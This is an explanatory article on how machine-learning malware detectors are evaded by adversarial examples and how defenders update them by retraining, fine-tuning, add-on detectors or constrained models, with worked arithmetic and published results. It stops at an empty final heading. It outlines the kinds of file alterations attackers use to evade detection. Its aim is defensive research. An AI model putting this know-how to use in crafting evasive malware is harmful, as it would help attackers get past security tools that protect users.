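# Updating malware detectors against adversarial examples: full retraining or incremental learning

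## How malware detectors are evaded and updated

A malware detector is a program that decides whether a file is malicious or harmless. The oldest kind compares each file with a database of signatures, which are patterns that analysts have extracted from known malware. Signatures only catch malware that has already been collected, and new malicious files appear too fast for analysts to keep up. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu et al., 2021) cites a count by the security company Kaspersky of about 360,000 new malicious files a day in 2020, over 90% of them Windows programs. Antivirus vendors therefore also use machine learning. They fit a statistical model to a large collection of labelled files and use it to score previously unseen files.

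Such a model makes errors, and attackers can cause them deliberately. They alter a malicious program so that it behaves the same but its score falls in the harmless range. A defender who finds such programs has to change the detector, either by training a new one from scratch, continuing to train the old one, or adding a second one that runs after it. The choice affects how much work the update takes, how well the new detector resists the next attack, and which files it gets wrong that the old one got right.

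### Two standard detectors

Static detection classifies a file without running it, so it can stop a program before it does anything. Dynamic detection runs the file in an isolated environment and monitors what it does. This takes more computing, and some malware can detect the environment and hide its malicious behavior. Static detection can't be perfect because the general problem is undecidable, meaning no procedure can classify every possible program correctly.

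Windows .exe and .dll files use the Portable Executable (PE) format. A PE file starts with headers that Windows uses to load it, though part of the header is kept only for compatibility with MS-DOS. The sections after the headers contain code, data, icons and other resources, and the file may end with bytes that Windows never loads into memory. A working program therefore contains a fair amount of material that it doesn't need to run.

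One of the two detectors that most of the research uses takes as input a fixed set of numbers (a feature vector) computed from the file. Anderson and Roth (2018), in *EMBER*, published code that computes this vector from a PE file, along with data on 1.1 million files. Their first version had 2,351 numbers per file. The second, which much later work uses, has 2,381. According to *Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files* (2022), the main change was a new group of features on the data directories, the header entries that point to such things as the import table. Some of the numbers are facts about the file, like its size or the number of functions it imports. Others can be computed without knowledge of the format: a histogram of the 256 byte values, a second histogram that pairs byte values with the disorder (entropy) of the bytes around them, and statistics on readable strings.

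Names are harder to fit into a fixed-length vector, because there is no fixed list of functions that a program can import. The EMBER code uses the hashing trick, in which a fixed formula assigns each name to one of a set number of slots (1,024 for imported functions). Different names sometimes land in the same slot. The vector always has the same length, but nobody can recover the list of functions from it.

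A gradient-boosted decision tree model then turns the vector into a score. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about feature values that ends in a number. Boosting trains many trees in sequence, fitting each one to the remaining errors of the earlier trees, and adds up their outputs. Anderson and Roth's baseline had 100 trees.

The other detector does without a feature list. Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017), in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, trained a neural network called MalConv on the bytes themselves. It works as follows:

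- MalConv takes up to 2 MB of a file. As *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (2018) describes, it pads shorter files to that length and drops whatever lies beyond it.
- It replaces each byte with eight learned numbers, since byte values have no natural order: the same value can be a letter in one place and part of an instruction in another.
- It cuts the result into adjoining windows of 500 bytes (about 4,200 of them at full length) and applies 128 learned pattern detectors, called filters, to every window.
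- For each filter, only the strongest response anywhere in the file goes forward. A small final layer turns the 128 responses into a probability that the file is malicious.

Keeping only the strongest response makes sense for programs because the blocks of a PE file can appear in almost any order, and an infected program may be ordinary software except for one small region.

On the first EMBER files, the trees did slightly better than MalConv. With under 0.1% of harmless files flagged, the trees caught about 93% of the malicious ones and MalConv caught 92.2%. Fitting the trees took 3 hours on a laptop, after 20 hours of computing the vectors, while MalConv took ten days on two graphics processors. These figures are from 2018, and Anderson and Roth call the dataset relatively easy because they kept only malicious files that more than 40 antivirus products had flagged. Researchers still use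 the design. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) extended the feature list to 2,568 numbers, collected 3.2 million newer files and again chose boosted trees as the benchmark model. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) uses a classifier trained on the 2018 files. For raw bytes, *Bytes to Threats* (2026) describes a move from convolutional networks like MalConv to transformers, the architecture behind language models.

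### The threshold

Both models output a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the detector blocks a file. *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018) uses 0.5 for MalConv. Defenders more often choose a threshold that meets a target false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless files flagged as malicious. Anderson and Roth had to set their threshold at 0.871 to get the FPR under 0.1%. This lowered recall, the share of malicious files detected, to about 93%, from above 98% at an FPR of 1%.

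An FPR of 1% is high for a malware detector. *Updating Windows Malware Detectors* (Kozak, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) tested its models on 24,202 harmless files, so an FPR of 1% means 242 false alarms, 0.1% means 24, and 0.01% means two or three. On real computers, harmless files outnumber malicious ones by even more. If a detector with 95% recall scans a million harmless files and a thousand malicious ones, an FPR of 1% produces 10,000 false alarms and 950 correct ones. At 0.1%, false alarms still slightly outnumber correct ones, by 1,000 to 950. Joyce and colleagues say that many detection tasks need an FPR below 0.1%, and even a single false alarm can be serious if it blocks a file that Windows needs.

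With only 24,202 harmless files in the test set, the two or three that score highest set the threshold at a false positive rate of 0.01%. A few unusual files could therefore move the threshold a long way and change the measured recall. Results at 1% are more stable but less representative of practical use.

An updated detector also needs its own threshold. Training on adversarial examples may raise the scores of all files, and if the threshold stayed the same, the updated model would then detect some malware that the old model could have detected with a lower threshold. Kozak and colleagues therefore set each model's threshold separately, so that all models have the same false positive rate (FPR) on the same harmless files.

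### What counts as an adversarial example

In malware detection, an adversarial example is a malicious program altered so that a detector classifies it as harmless while the program keeps its function. The idea comes from image recognition, where an attacker shifts some pixel values slightly and the result is still an image. Programs are much easier to break. According to Ling and colleagues, the alteration must preserve the file format, the ability to run, and the malicious behaviour. A file that crashes, or that runs but no longer steals anything, is useless to the attacker even if it evades the detector. Published attacks mostly edit little-used header fields, fill unused space, add material from harmless programs, or compress the whole program.

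Changing a file is different from changing its feature vector. Let *z* be a file, *φ*(*z*) its feature vector and *f*(*x*) the detector's verdict on a vector *x*. In a feature-space attack, the attacker looks for a vector *x′* near *φ*(*z*) such that *f*(*x′*) is "harmless", which is a numerical problem and often an easy one. In a problem-space attack, the attacker has to produce a working program *z′* such that *f*(*φ*(*z′*)) is "harmless".

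Getting from *x′* to *z′* is difficult. Many files share one EMBER vector, because histograms and hashing discard information, and many vectors correspond to no file, such as one with an imported-function count of zero but full import slots. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) formalise this gap in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. They call the unintended changes side-effect features. For example, text added to a file to shift its string statistics also changes its size, byte histogram and entropy, and any of those changes may push the score back up. Under their framework, an attacker must specify which alterations are available, which behaviour is preserved, whether the result would look plausible to a human analyst, and whether it would survive routine clean-up such as the removal of dead code.

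No general procedure can establish that two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues consider a program's function preserved if the modified version passes a chosen set of tests. An experiment that reports functional adversarial examples relies either on such tests or on the claim that its alterations are safe by construction.

Adversarial vectors are much easier to produce than adversarial programs. A defender who trains a detector on vectors alone may harden it against files that no one could build, while leaving it vulnerable to files that attackers can build.

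A detector's high accuracy on ordinary malware is poor evidence that it will catch evasive malware. Joyce and colleagues set aside 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on the scanning service VirusTotal had flagged at first, though these aren't necessarily adversarial examples. They tested a model trained on all the file types in the dataset, using a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The model scored 0.997 on the regular test set but 0.57 on the set-aside files. Part of the drop occurs because the measure falls when malicious files are rare in the test. Rarity is unlikely to explain all of it, because the model scored 0.90 on malware from families absent from the training data, which was even rarer in its test.

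### The routes after a discovery

Suppose that the defender has found a batch of adversarial examples. The usual remedy is adversarial training, which means training a detector on such files with the label "malicious", normally together with ordinary data. That settles what goes into the training set but leaves open what happens to the old model. There are five main routes:

- In full retraining, the defender discards the old model and fits a new one on all the old and new data.
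- Fine-tuning continues from the existing model. It counts as incremental training only if the old data don't all go in again; often none of them do.
- Continual learning is a family of methods for a whole series of incremental updates. They try to keep what the model learned earlier, for instance by mixing a sample of old files into each round.
- An add-on detector is a second model that rechecks only the files that the first has passed as harmless. Kozak and colleagues built one, EXE-scanner, and trained it on harmless files and adversarial examples without any unaltered malware, on the reasoning that the first model should already catch that.
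- A local patch is a correction that the defender confines to files resembling the ones just found, such as a narrow rule, with verdicts on everything else left as they were.

These categories overlap. *The Curious Case of Machine Learning In Malware Detection* (Saad, Briguglio and Elmiligi, 2019) proposes many small detectors, each for a single malware family or even a single specimen, which the defender can add or discard without retraining the rest. This scheme resembles both an add-on and a patch. The paper is a position paper and reports no measurements of the scheme.

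### Three costs under one name

Saad and colleagues based their proposal on the burden of frequent retraining. They argued that malware can change its behaviour within a day, so models go stale and need repeated refitting. This complaint is common, but it conflates three burdens that have little to do with each other.

Fitting the model is one part of updating a detector, and the time it takes depends on the type of model. In 2017, Raff and colleagues needed a month to train MalConv on 2 million files, using a machine with eight graphics processors. Boosted trees take far less time. Kozak and colleagues report 1,374 seconds for full retraining, 290 for fitting the add-on and 24 for the incremental update. The incremental update is about 57 times faster than full retraining, but it saves less than 23 minutes, which matters to a defender who updates every hour and hardly at all to one who updates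 every month.

Full retraining requires the defender to keep the old training data. The 2018 EMBER training set has 600,000 labelled files, as *Towards an Automated Pipeline for Detecting and Classifying Malware through Machine Learning* (2021) describes. Stored as vectors of 2,381 four-byte numbers, they take up only about 5.7 GB. MalConv needs the files' bytes, however, and at up to 2 MB a file the same collection could reach 1.2 TB. A defender who has kept only the vectors also can't add the extra features in the 2025 version of the feature list, because those have to be extracted from the original files. Labels need updating too, because antivirus verdicts change. Joyce and colleagues therefore looked up every file again at least 90 days after it first appeared.

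The defender also has to produce the adversarial examples. A handful of files caught in the wild is rarely enough to train on, so the defender runs attack tools against a detector to make more. Kozak and colleagues made 119,411 of them for training from 26,531 malicious files, and used the same set in all three of their updates. Their incremental update therefore took 98% less fitting time than full retraining, but required just as much work to generate examples. Cutting back on that work can weaken the detector, unlike shortening the fitting time. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection*, conclude from their survey that the effectiveness of adversarial training is limited by how well the defender can identify the most powerful attack.

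| Route | Fitting | Old data | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | A whole new model | All of it | A large set |
| Incremental training | A short continuation | Little or none | A large set |
| Continual learning | A short continuation each round | Often a sample | New ones each round |
| Add-on detector | A second model | Mainly harmless files | A large set |
| Local patch | Little or none | Enough to check for side effects | Perhaps only those found |

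### Forgetting and flips

Catastrophic forgetting, a loss of accuracy on old data after training on new data, is the standard worry about incremental training. Training adjusts the model's parameters to fit the new files, and the training set contains nothing to keep the model accurate on the old ones.

Counting flips is a finer measure that compares the old and updated models file by file. A malware flip is a malicious file that the old model classified correctly and the updated model misclassifies. A goodware flip is a harmless file that changes in the same way. Kozak and colleagues call both kinds of flip regression, a term they take from work on updating image classifiers.

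Flips can occur even when overall detection improves. Suppose the old model catches 900 out of 1,000 malicious files and the updated one catches 930. The update may have gained 30 detections and lost none, or gained 80 and lost 50. Recall is the same in both cases, but in the second, 50 known threats already in circulation evade detection again. This can happen even with full retraining on all the old data. Keeping that data removes the usual cause of forgetting, but retraining still produces a different model, which will classify some borderline files differently from the old one.

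An unchanged false positive rate (FPR) can conceal goodware flips, which are harmless files that the old model allowed and the updated model flags. Suppose both models raise 242 false alarms on the same 24,202 harmless files. If 50 of the updated model's alarms are new, 50 old ones have disappeared and the FPR is the same, but users of the 50 newly flagged programs will find them blocked.

### Four tests of an update

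To judge an update, a defender needs to know four things about it.

An updated detector can be tested on known adversarial examples, meaning new files from the same attack tools that supplied its training set. This test is the easiest to pass and the least informative, because a model can pass it by learning the traces that particular tools leave. For EXE-scanner, these traces included an unusual number of sections and a large file size, but many harmless programs are also large.

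In an adaptive attack, the attacker builds new examples against the updated detector instead of reusing those that beat its predecessor. A determined opponent would do this, so testing with adaptive attacks is a better measure of how well the update works than testing with the old examples. The result still depends on which attacks the testers tried and how long they ran them.

Recall on unaltered malware at a fixed false positive rate (FPR), along with flips of both kinds, shows how an update affects ordinary files. The age of the test files also matters, because malicious and harmless software both change over the years and an old model becomes less accurate, which is called concept drift. Kozak and colleagues trained on files from before 2022 and tested both methods on files from that period and on files from 2022 to 2024. For the later files they kept the thresholds set on the earlier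 ones, as a defender in the field would have to, so the FPR could change.

A comparison of full retraining and incremental learning should report fitting time, the amount of data stored and the number of adversarial examples generated separately, because fitting time alone will nearly always favour the incremental update.

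## What each update rule changes in a detector

Full retraining and incremental training can produce different detectors even from the same adversarial examples with the same labels. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) calls them cold-start retraining and warm-start fine-tuning. A cold start learns every parameter from scratch, while a warm start adjusts the old values, and the update rule determines how far and in which direction they move. Many of the consequences can be worked out by arithmetic, without an experiment.

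### The objective of adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters *θ* that keep the average loss low. The loss *L*(*θ*; *x*, *y*) is a number that grows as the model's score for a feature vector *x* gets further from the correct label *y*. Adversarial training lets an attacker alter *x* before the loss counts. In the standard form, which Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) give in *How to Train your Antivirus*, the defender solves

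min over *θ* of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*θ*; *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

where *δ* is the attacker's change to the vector and *ε* limits its size. The objective has two nested steps:

- The inner step (the max) keeps the model fixed and searches for the change that raises its loss the most. This is the attack.
- The outer step (the min) keeps the altered vectors fixed and adjusts *θ* to lower the loss on them. This is ordinary training on unusual data.

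Once *θ* has changed, the old alterations may no longer be the worst ones, so training alternates between the two steps.

The formula comes from image recognition and has to be changed for malware. Usually only malicious files are altered, since developers of harmless programs have no reason to make them look like malware. The size limit *ε* also makes little sense, because users don't see a program's bytes as they see an image, and the attacker only needs the program to keep working. The inner step should therefore search over the working files *z′* that an attacker could make from a malicious file *z*, and compute the loss on their feature vectors *φ*(*z′*). Tsingenopoulos and colleagues point out that the usual method for the inner step, following the gradient of the loss, often produces vectors that no valid program has.

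For a realistic detector, defenders only approximate the inner step, by running some attack tools for a limited time. The outer step then trains the detector on whatever files the tools found, which lowers the loss on those files, but the true worst-case loss may be much higher. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues describe adversarially trained models as biased towards the distortions they were trained on, and cite earlier work in which such training made a model weaker against other attacks.

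### A bound for repeated retraining

Under stronger assumptions, alternating between attack and training does give a guarantee. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, analysed the following loop:

1. Fit the model on the original data plus all adversarial examples collected so far.
2. For every malicious training file, compute the attacker's best alteration against this model.
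3. Add the alterations that the training set doesn't contain yet and return to step 1. If there are none, stop.

When the loop stops, the final model's loss under attack is at most its loss on the enlarged training set. By then, the training set contains the attacker's best reply to the final model for every malicious file, so the training loss equals the loss under attack plus other terms that can't be negative.

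This is useful because the defender can measure the training loss directly. But the guarantee requires the simulated attacker to be as good as the real one. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen note that finding the best evasion is computationally intractable for many models, so a real attacker may well find a better one than the simulation does. The bound also covers only the malicious files in the training set, and the defender loses the guarantee by deleting added examples or giving them less weight to restore the balance between malicious and harmless files.

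Step 1 is full retraining, once per round. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen say that a defender who trains by stochastic gradient descent (many small parameter changes, each computed from a few files) can instead take steps on the newly added malicious examples alone. The inequality in the proof holds for any final parameters, however the defender reached them, provided that the accumulated set contains the attacker's replies to them. But it uses the loss on all the data, so if steps on the new examples raise the loss on the old files, the bound stays true but becomes useless. An incremental routine that discards the adversarial examples from earlier rounds may not even meet the inequality's condition, because the attacker's best reply to the new model may be one of the discarded files.

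In experiments on spam and handwritten digits, the loop stopped after 5 to 20 rounds. The experiments didn't include malware, where the second step is much harder because a reply has to be a working program.

### Continuing to train trees and networks

Kozak and colleagues used boosted trees on EMBER features. Continuing to train such a model adds new trees and leaves the old ones unchanged. The training software computes the model's error on each new file, which for the usual loss is the label (1 for malicious, 0 for harmless) minus the predicted probability. A malicious file that evades detection with a predicted probability of 0.1 has an error of 0.9, while one the model already scores at 0.99 has an error of 0.01. Each new tree uses the features to split the files into groups with similar errors, and assigns each group a number that the model adds to the score of every file in it.

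If the new batch contains only malicious files, all the errors are positive, so every group in every new tree gets a positive number. This raises every file's score, including those of harmless files. The batch needs harmless files to counteract this, even if the defender only wants to fix missed malware.

A defender who updates a detector by adding trees can undo the update exactly by removing them, but the old trees keep contributing to the score. Suppose the old trees heavily lower the score for some harmless-looking property that attackers can easily add. Full retraining can use the adversarial examples to pick different questions from the first tree onwards. An incremental update has to offset the old trees' effect with new ones, and it only does so for files that resemble the new batch.

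A neural network has no separate parts to add or remove. Fine-tuning computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a small step the opposite way:

*θ′* = *θ* − *η* × gradient of *L*

Only the step size *η* and the number of steps limit how far the network moves from the old model. In MalConv, all files share the same 128 filters and the same byte representations, so a step that raises the score of one evading file also changes the scores of others. The gradient passes only through the windows that gave each filter its strongest response. If some of these windows lie in material that the attacker copied from a harmless program, fine-tuning may make the network treat that material as more indicative of malware, with little change in how it treats the malicious part.

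### The smallest change that fixes one file

We can calculate exactly how an update changes a linear detector. Such a detector multiplies each feature of a file by a weight, adds the results and classifies the file as malicious if the score, *w*·*x*, is at least 0. Let *y* be +1 for a malicious file and −1 for a harmless one. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − *y* *w*·*x*), is zero only if the score is on the correct side of 0 by at least 1.

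*Online Passive-Aggressive Algorithms* (Crammer, Dekel and colleagues, 2006) introduced a family of update rules that solve a small constrained optimization problem for each example. The basic rule chooses the new weights *w′* closest to the old weights *w* that bring the loss on the current file to zero. If the loss is already zero, the weights stay the same (the passive part). Otherwise, the rule changes them as much as needed to bring the loss to zero (the aggressive part).

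The solution is easy to derive. Any change to the weights at right angles to *x* would make *w′* more distant without affecting the file's score, so the best change lies along *x*. Adding *t* *y* *x* to the weights moves *y* times the score by *t* times the squared length of *x*, and this movement has to equal the hinge loss. Hence

*w′* = *w* + *t* *y* *x*, with *t* = hinge loss / squared length of *x*

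The rule also changes the score of any other file *u* by *t* *y* (*x*·*u*). If features are either 0 or 1, *x*·*u* is the number of features that the two files share, so the score of every other file, malicious or harmless, changes in proportion to its overlap with the corrected file.

Raff, Filar and Holt (2020), in *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives*, use the full correction on the last layer of a MalConv-style network to patch deployed detectors. They explain that training normally caps *t* because one mislabelled file can otherwise ruin the model, and that capping improved accuracy considerably. Their reason for not updating trees this way is that existing online tree-learning methods need several examples before they change a tree's structure or predictions, and a defender may have only one or two.

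### A worked example

An imaginary detector has five features, each present (1) or absent (0), with weights (1, 1, −1.2, −1.2, −3). The first two features are typical of malware and the other three are typical of harmless software. A malicious program with only the first two features scores 2, and the detector catches it. The attacker can only add features.

File A is an evading version of this program with features (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) and a score of −0.4. Its hinge loss is 1.4 and its squared length is 4, so *t* = 0.35. The passive-aggressive update adds 0.35 to each of the first four weights, which gives (1.35, 1.35, −0.85, −0.85, −3) and raises file A's score to 1.0.

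File B is another evading version, (1, 1, 0, 0, 1), which the defender hasn't seen. The last column of the table shows the results if the defender then limits every weight to between −1 and 1, which changes the weights to (1, 1, −0.85, −0.85, −1).

| File | Features | Old score | After the update | After the update and the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original malware | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
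| Evading file A | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) | −0.4 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Evading file B | (1, 1, 0, 0, 1) | −1.0 | −0.3 | 1.0 |
| Harmless file | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Evading file C | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | −3.4 | −2.0 | −0.7 |

The update corrects the detector's error on A but leaves B undetected. It also makes the detector flag the harmless file, which is a goodware flip. B and the harmless file each share two features with A, so the update raises both scores by 0.7, regardless of which file is malicious.

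After the update, the attacker can still get the original malware past the detector by adding only the fifth feature, because that feature's weight is still −3. With the limit in place, the attacker has to add all three harmless-looking features, as in file C, because even the best pair leaves a score of 0.15.

The update corrects an example, and the limit caps how much an attacker gains from each change. The two can conflict, as they do here, where the limit lowers A from 1.0 to 0.3, below the margin the update had just achieved. Alternating them would raise A back towards 1.0, but it would also raise the harmless file back towards 0.5.

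A new threshold would clear the harmless file. After the update and the limit, a threshold of 0.2 clears it and still catches A and B. After the update alone, a threshold of 0.6 clears it and catches A, but B gets through at either threshold.

### Limiting what each change can achieve

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, built a detector based on this kind of limit. They call a learning method adversary-aware when its designers planned it "from the ground up" to resist evasion. They started with Drebin, an Android malware detector that uses a linear model. Its features record whether an app contains particular strings, such as permissions and function names.

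Sensitivity here means the drop in a detector's score per changed feature. If an attacker changes *K* features, the average drop can't exceed the average of the *K* largest weights (ignoring signs), which can't exceed the largest weight. An attacker who starts from a file with score *s* therefore has to change at least *s* / (largest weight) features to reach zero. A detector is harder to evade when it spreads the same evidence over many features than when it relies heavily on a few.

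Demontis and colleagues train the usual linear model, a support vector machine, but keep every weight between a lower and an upper limit. The limits can differ between features, since some may be harder for an attacker to change. They chose the limits by simulating attacks on held-out data and balancing resistance to attack against ordinary accuracy.

The test used 121,329 harmless and 5,615 malicious apps, with 10,000 features and an attacker who knew every weight. At a false positive rate of 1%, the standard model's detection rate fell to 60% after two features were changed, while the bounded model's fell that far only after fifteen. The paper describes this as an improvement of about ten times, though the ratio of the two figures is 7.5. Without an attack, the bounded model detected only slightly less malware than the standard one.

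These results are from 2017, and the simulated attacks changed feature vectors without building the corresponding apps. Here, this probably makes the test harder for the detector, since some of the changes might be impossible in a working app. The test also measures an attacker's effort by the number of features changed. That is reasonable for Drebin, where adding a string usually switches on one feature, but much less so for EMBER, where one edit can change hundreds of features as a side effect. The number of changed features is then a poor measure of the number of edits.

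### Does a limit require full retraining?

"From the ground up" refers to the design of the learning method, and a defender could in principle apply the method to an existing model. The algorithm that Demontis and colleagues use starts from random weights within the limits. At each step it takes a small random sample of the training data, moves the weights along the gradient, and resets any out-of-range weight to the nearest limit. This reset does not depend on the starting weights.

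The training data matter more than the starting weights. The training objective has a single best set of weights for a given dataset, so training on all the old and new data should produce the same weights whether it starts from random weights or from the old model, though starting from the old model may be faster. Training on the new files alone has a different optimum. Resetting the weights at each step still keeps them within the limits, but the minimum number of changes an attacker needs is the file's score divided by the largest weight, and the limits control only the weight, not the score. If the update lowers the scores of old malware, those files become easier to disguise.

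Adding a limit to a model that never had one is riskier. In the worked example, the limit changes the last weight from −3 to −1. A harmless program with features (1, 1, 0, 0, 1) would then score 1.0 instead of −1.0, and the detector would block it. The old weight was presumably −3 because many harmless files in the training data had that feature, and the defender needs those files to find out what else has to change.

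So a defender can plausibly maintain a limit through incremental updates if the model had it from the start, but adding one later calls for refitting the model on representative old data, especially harmless files. This is a deduction from the algorithm, since Demontis and colleagues trained only from random weights on full training sets. They left nonlinear models, including boosted trees and neural networks, to future work.

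### Detectors that are robust by design

Limiting the weights means an attacker needs more changes to evade detection, but one who can make enough of them still succeeds, as with file C. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, set a stronger requirement. Given a set *M* of transformations that attackers can apply to a program, a detector is robust if no sequence of them, however long, can turn a malicious verdict into a harmless one.

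An attacker provably can't reduce the classifier's score if two conditions hold. The first is that no transformation in *M* can lower any feature, so the attacker can only raise features. The second is that the classifier is monotonic, meaning that its score never falls when a feature rises.

In the worked example, the attacker can only add features, so the first condition holds. The second requires that no weight be negative, which amounts to a lower limit of 0 in the method of Demontis and colleagues, who tried limits no higher than −0.1. Limiting the updated weights to the range from 0 to 1 gives (1, 1, 0, 0, 0). Files A, B and C all score 2, and no addition can change that. The harmless file scores 1, so a threshold of 1.5 would clear it. However, no feature can now lower a program's score, so the detector flags every harmless program that has the first two features, whatever else it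 contains.

The measurements show a similar drawback. Gimenez and colleagues picked 40 features by hand that are hard to lower without the source code, such as the number of sections and the number of imported functions. They trained several models on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 harmless files, with these features and with EMBER's, and then ran eight attacks, each limited to 60 seconds, on 200 malicious files that the model had detected. The AUC in the table measures how well a model ranks malicious files above harmless ones over all thresholds. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

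| Model | Features | AUC | Files that resisted every attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | EMBER | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | EMBER | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Boosted trees | 40 hand-picked | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 40 hand-picked | 76.2% | 100% |

Making the trees monotonic didn't help at all on EMBER features. The proof needs both conditions, and EMBER fails the first because its histograms record proportions. If a byte value makes up 10% of a file and the attacker doubles the file's length with other bytes, the proportion falls to 5%. On the hand-picked features, ordinary trees already resisted nearly all attacks. Making them monotonic stopped the last 1% and provided a certificate, but it lowered AUC by 16 points, which is hard to justify unless the defender highly values the certificate itself.

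Choosing features by hand takes an expert, so the same paper proposes ERDALT (Empirically Robust by Design with Adversarial Linear Transformation), a neural network that learns combinations of features from examples of attacks. It needs copies of each file from before and after an alteration, and subtracts their feature vectors to get a perturbation vector. The first layer forms weighted sums of the original features, and training pushes it towards sums that no known perturbation vector lowers. The layers above it are monotonic.

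For instance, if attackers can replace one system function with an equivalent one, they can lower the first function's count while raising the second's, so a monotonic classifier can't safely use the first count. But the sum of the two counts doesn't change, and the first layer can learn to use it.

Gimenez and colleagues prove that the design is robust if there are finitely many perturbation vectors and the defender knows all of them during training. A chain of alterations changes the features by the sum of their perturbation vectors. None of these vectors lowers any output of the first layer, so their sum doesn't either. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. On EMBER features, the effect of an alteration depends on the file. Adding 100 kB of other bytes reduces a byte value's share from 10% to 5% in a 100 kB file, but only from 10% to 9% in a 900 kB file. Gimenez and colleagues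 therefore claim only empirical robustness for ERDALT, not certified robustness.

Trained on 1,033 adversarial examples, ERDALT on EMBER features reached an AUC of 93.0%, and 96.0% of files resisted every attack. An ordinary neural network reached an AUC of 91.6%, and 82.0% of files resisted every attack. Most of the gain in resistance came from ERDALT's first layer, which alone raised the share of resistant files to 91.0%, while the monotonic layers alone lowered it to 71.5%.

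Plain adversarial training did about as well as ERDALT, though. Boosted trees trained on the same number of examples kept an AUC of 97.6%, and Gimenez and colleagues report that about 95% of attacks failed under adversarial training. A defender who expects the same kinds of attack therefore has little reason to prefer ERDALT. Its advantage would have to show up against longer attacks, since in theory it covers any chain of known alterations. The limit of 60 seconds per attack left little chance to see this. AUC is also a poor guide to performance at practical thresholds, because it averages over false positive rates that no defender would accept.

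### What no update of the weights can fix

The detector scores a file *z* using only its feature vector, *φ*(*z*). If a malicious file and a harmless file have the same vector, they get the same score whatever the detector's weights or trees, so neither full retraining nor fine-tuning on the same features can separate them. Demontis and colleagues found something close to this when they simulated an attacker who imitated harmless apps and could change many features. The malicious vectors became so similar to harmless ones that, they argue, no learning method could have told them apart. They attribute the weakness to the choice of features.

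The guarantees in this section depend on the features to different degrees. The bound for repeated retraining holds for any features, but it guarantees little if poor features leave the training loss high. The limit on weights also holds for any features, but it counts feature changes, and a few edits by the attacker may change many features. Robustness by monotonicity fails outright if an attacker can lower a feature that the model uses. The certificate covers only the transformations in *M*, so the defender has to check it again whenever attackers learn a new one.

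Fine-tuning an EMBER-based detector doesn't change how its features are computed, so every weakness that comes from that computation remains. MalConv learns its own features from a file's bytes, so fine-tuning the whole network changes them, but updating only the last layer, as Raff, Filar and Holt do, doesn't. After either kind of update, MalConv still reads only the first 2 MB of a file.

A monotonic detector stays monotonic through incremental updates if the defender adds only monotonic trees, because a sum of monotonic trees is monotonic. A single unconstrained tree can break this guarantee. The defender can also add new features this way, since the old trees don't use them. Removing a fragile feature is harder, because the old trees still use it no matter how many new trees are added. The defender has to discard those old trees and fit the model again.

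## Full retraining, incremental training and an added detector compared

Researchers had tried incremental training on adversarial malware by 2016, with uneven results. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) trained neural networks with two layers of 200 units on the data used for Drebin, the Android detector that Demontis and colleagues later modified. Their simulated attacker could add up to 20 features to a malicious app. These were all entries in the app's manifest, the file that declares its components and permissions, because adding a line there doesn't interfere with the code. The researchers measured the attack by its misclassification rate, the share of previously detected malicious apps that the network missed after the alteration.

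They then mixed 20, 100 or 250 adversarial examples with harmless apps, trained each network on the mixture for one more epoch (one pass over the data) and reran the attack on the updated network. The outcome depended on how much malware the original training batches contained. With 30% malware, 100 examples lowered the misclassification rate from 73% to 67%, but 250 examples raised it to as much as 79%. With 50% malware, 20 or 100 examples made almost no difference, and 250 lowered the rate from 69% to 68%.

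Gains of this size may be due to chance. Elsewhere in the paper, Grosse and colleagues give a rate of 63% for a network with the same layers and the same 30% share of malware. If that was a separate training run, two runs of one design differed by ten points, more than the gain from any of the updates. Distillation, which trains a new network to reproduce the old one's output probabilities, worked better, lowering the rate to 38.5% in the best case, though the new networks missed more ordinary malware. Grosse and colleagues tried only one round of updating and recommended repeating it.

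### Three updates to one detector

In May 2024, Kozak and colleagues published the most direct comparison so far, testing full retraining, incremental training and an added detector on the same baseline. Their May 2025 revision uses test files up to December 2024 and compares the updates at false positive rates (FPRs) of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

The baseline is a boosted-tree model on EMBER's 2,381 features, and fitting it took 1,144 seconds. They updated it in three ways:

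- For full retraining, they fitted a new model on all the ordinary programs, malicious and harmless, together with the adversarial examples.
- For the incremental update, they continued training the baseline on 100,000 harmless files and 119,411 adversarial examples.
- For the add-on, EXE-scanner, they fitted a separate boosted-tree model on those same 219,411 files and left the baseline alone.

The adversarial examples came from eleven configurations of published attack tools. Some overwrite a few dozen bytes in the file's header, and others insert whole sections copied from harmless programs. The average change per configuration ranged from 58 bytes to about 2.7 MB.

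The tools generated examples to evade MalConv or boosted trees that other researchers had trained, rather than the baseline itself. Kozak and colleagues then tested these examples on their own models. This is a transfer attack, the easiest kind to mount against an unknown detector and usually a weak one. In the first version of the paper, the baseline caught 94.8% of the test examples at an FPR of about 1% before any update, so the updates could add at most about 5% more.

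There are two test sets, one with files from before 2022, which also determines the thresholds, and one with files from 2022 to 2024.

### What an added detector can change

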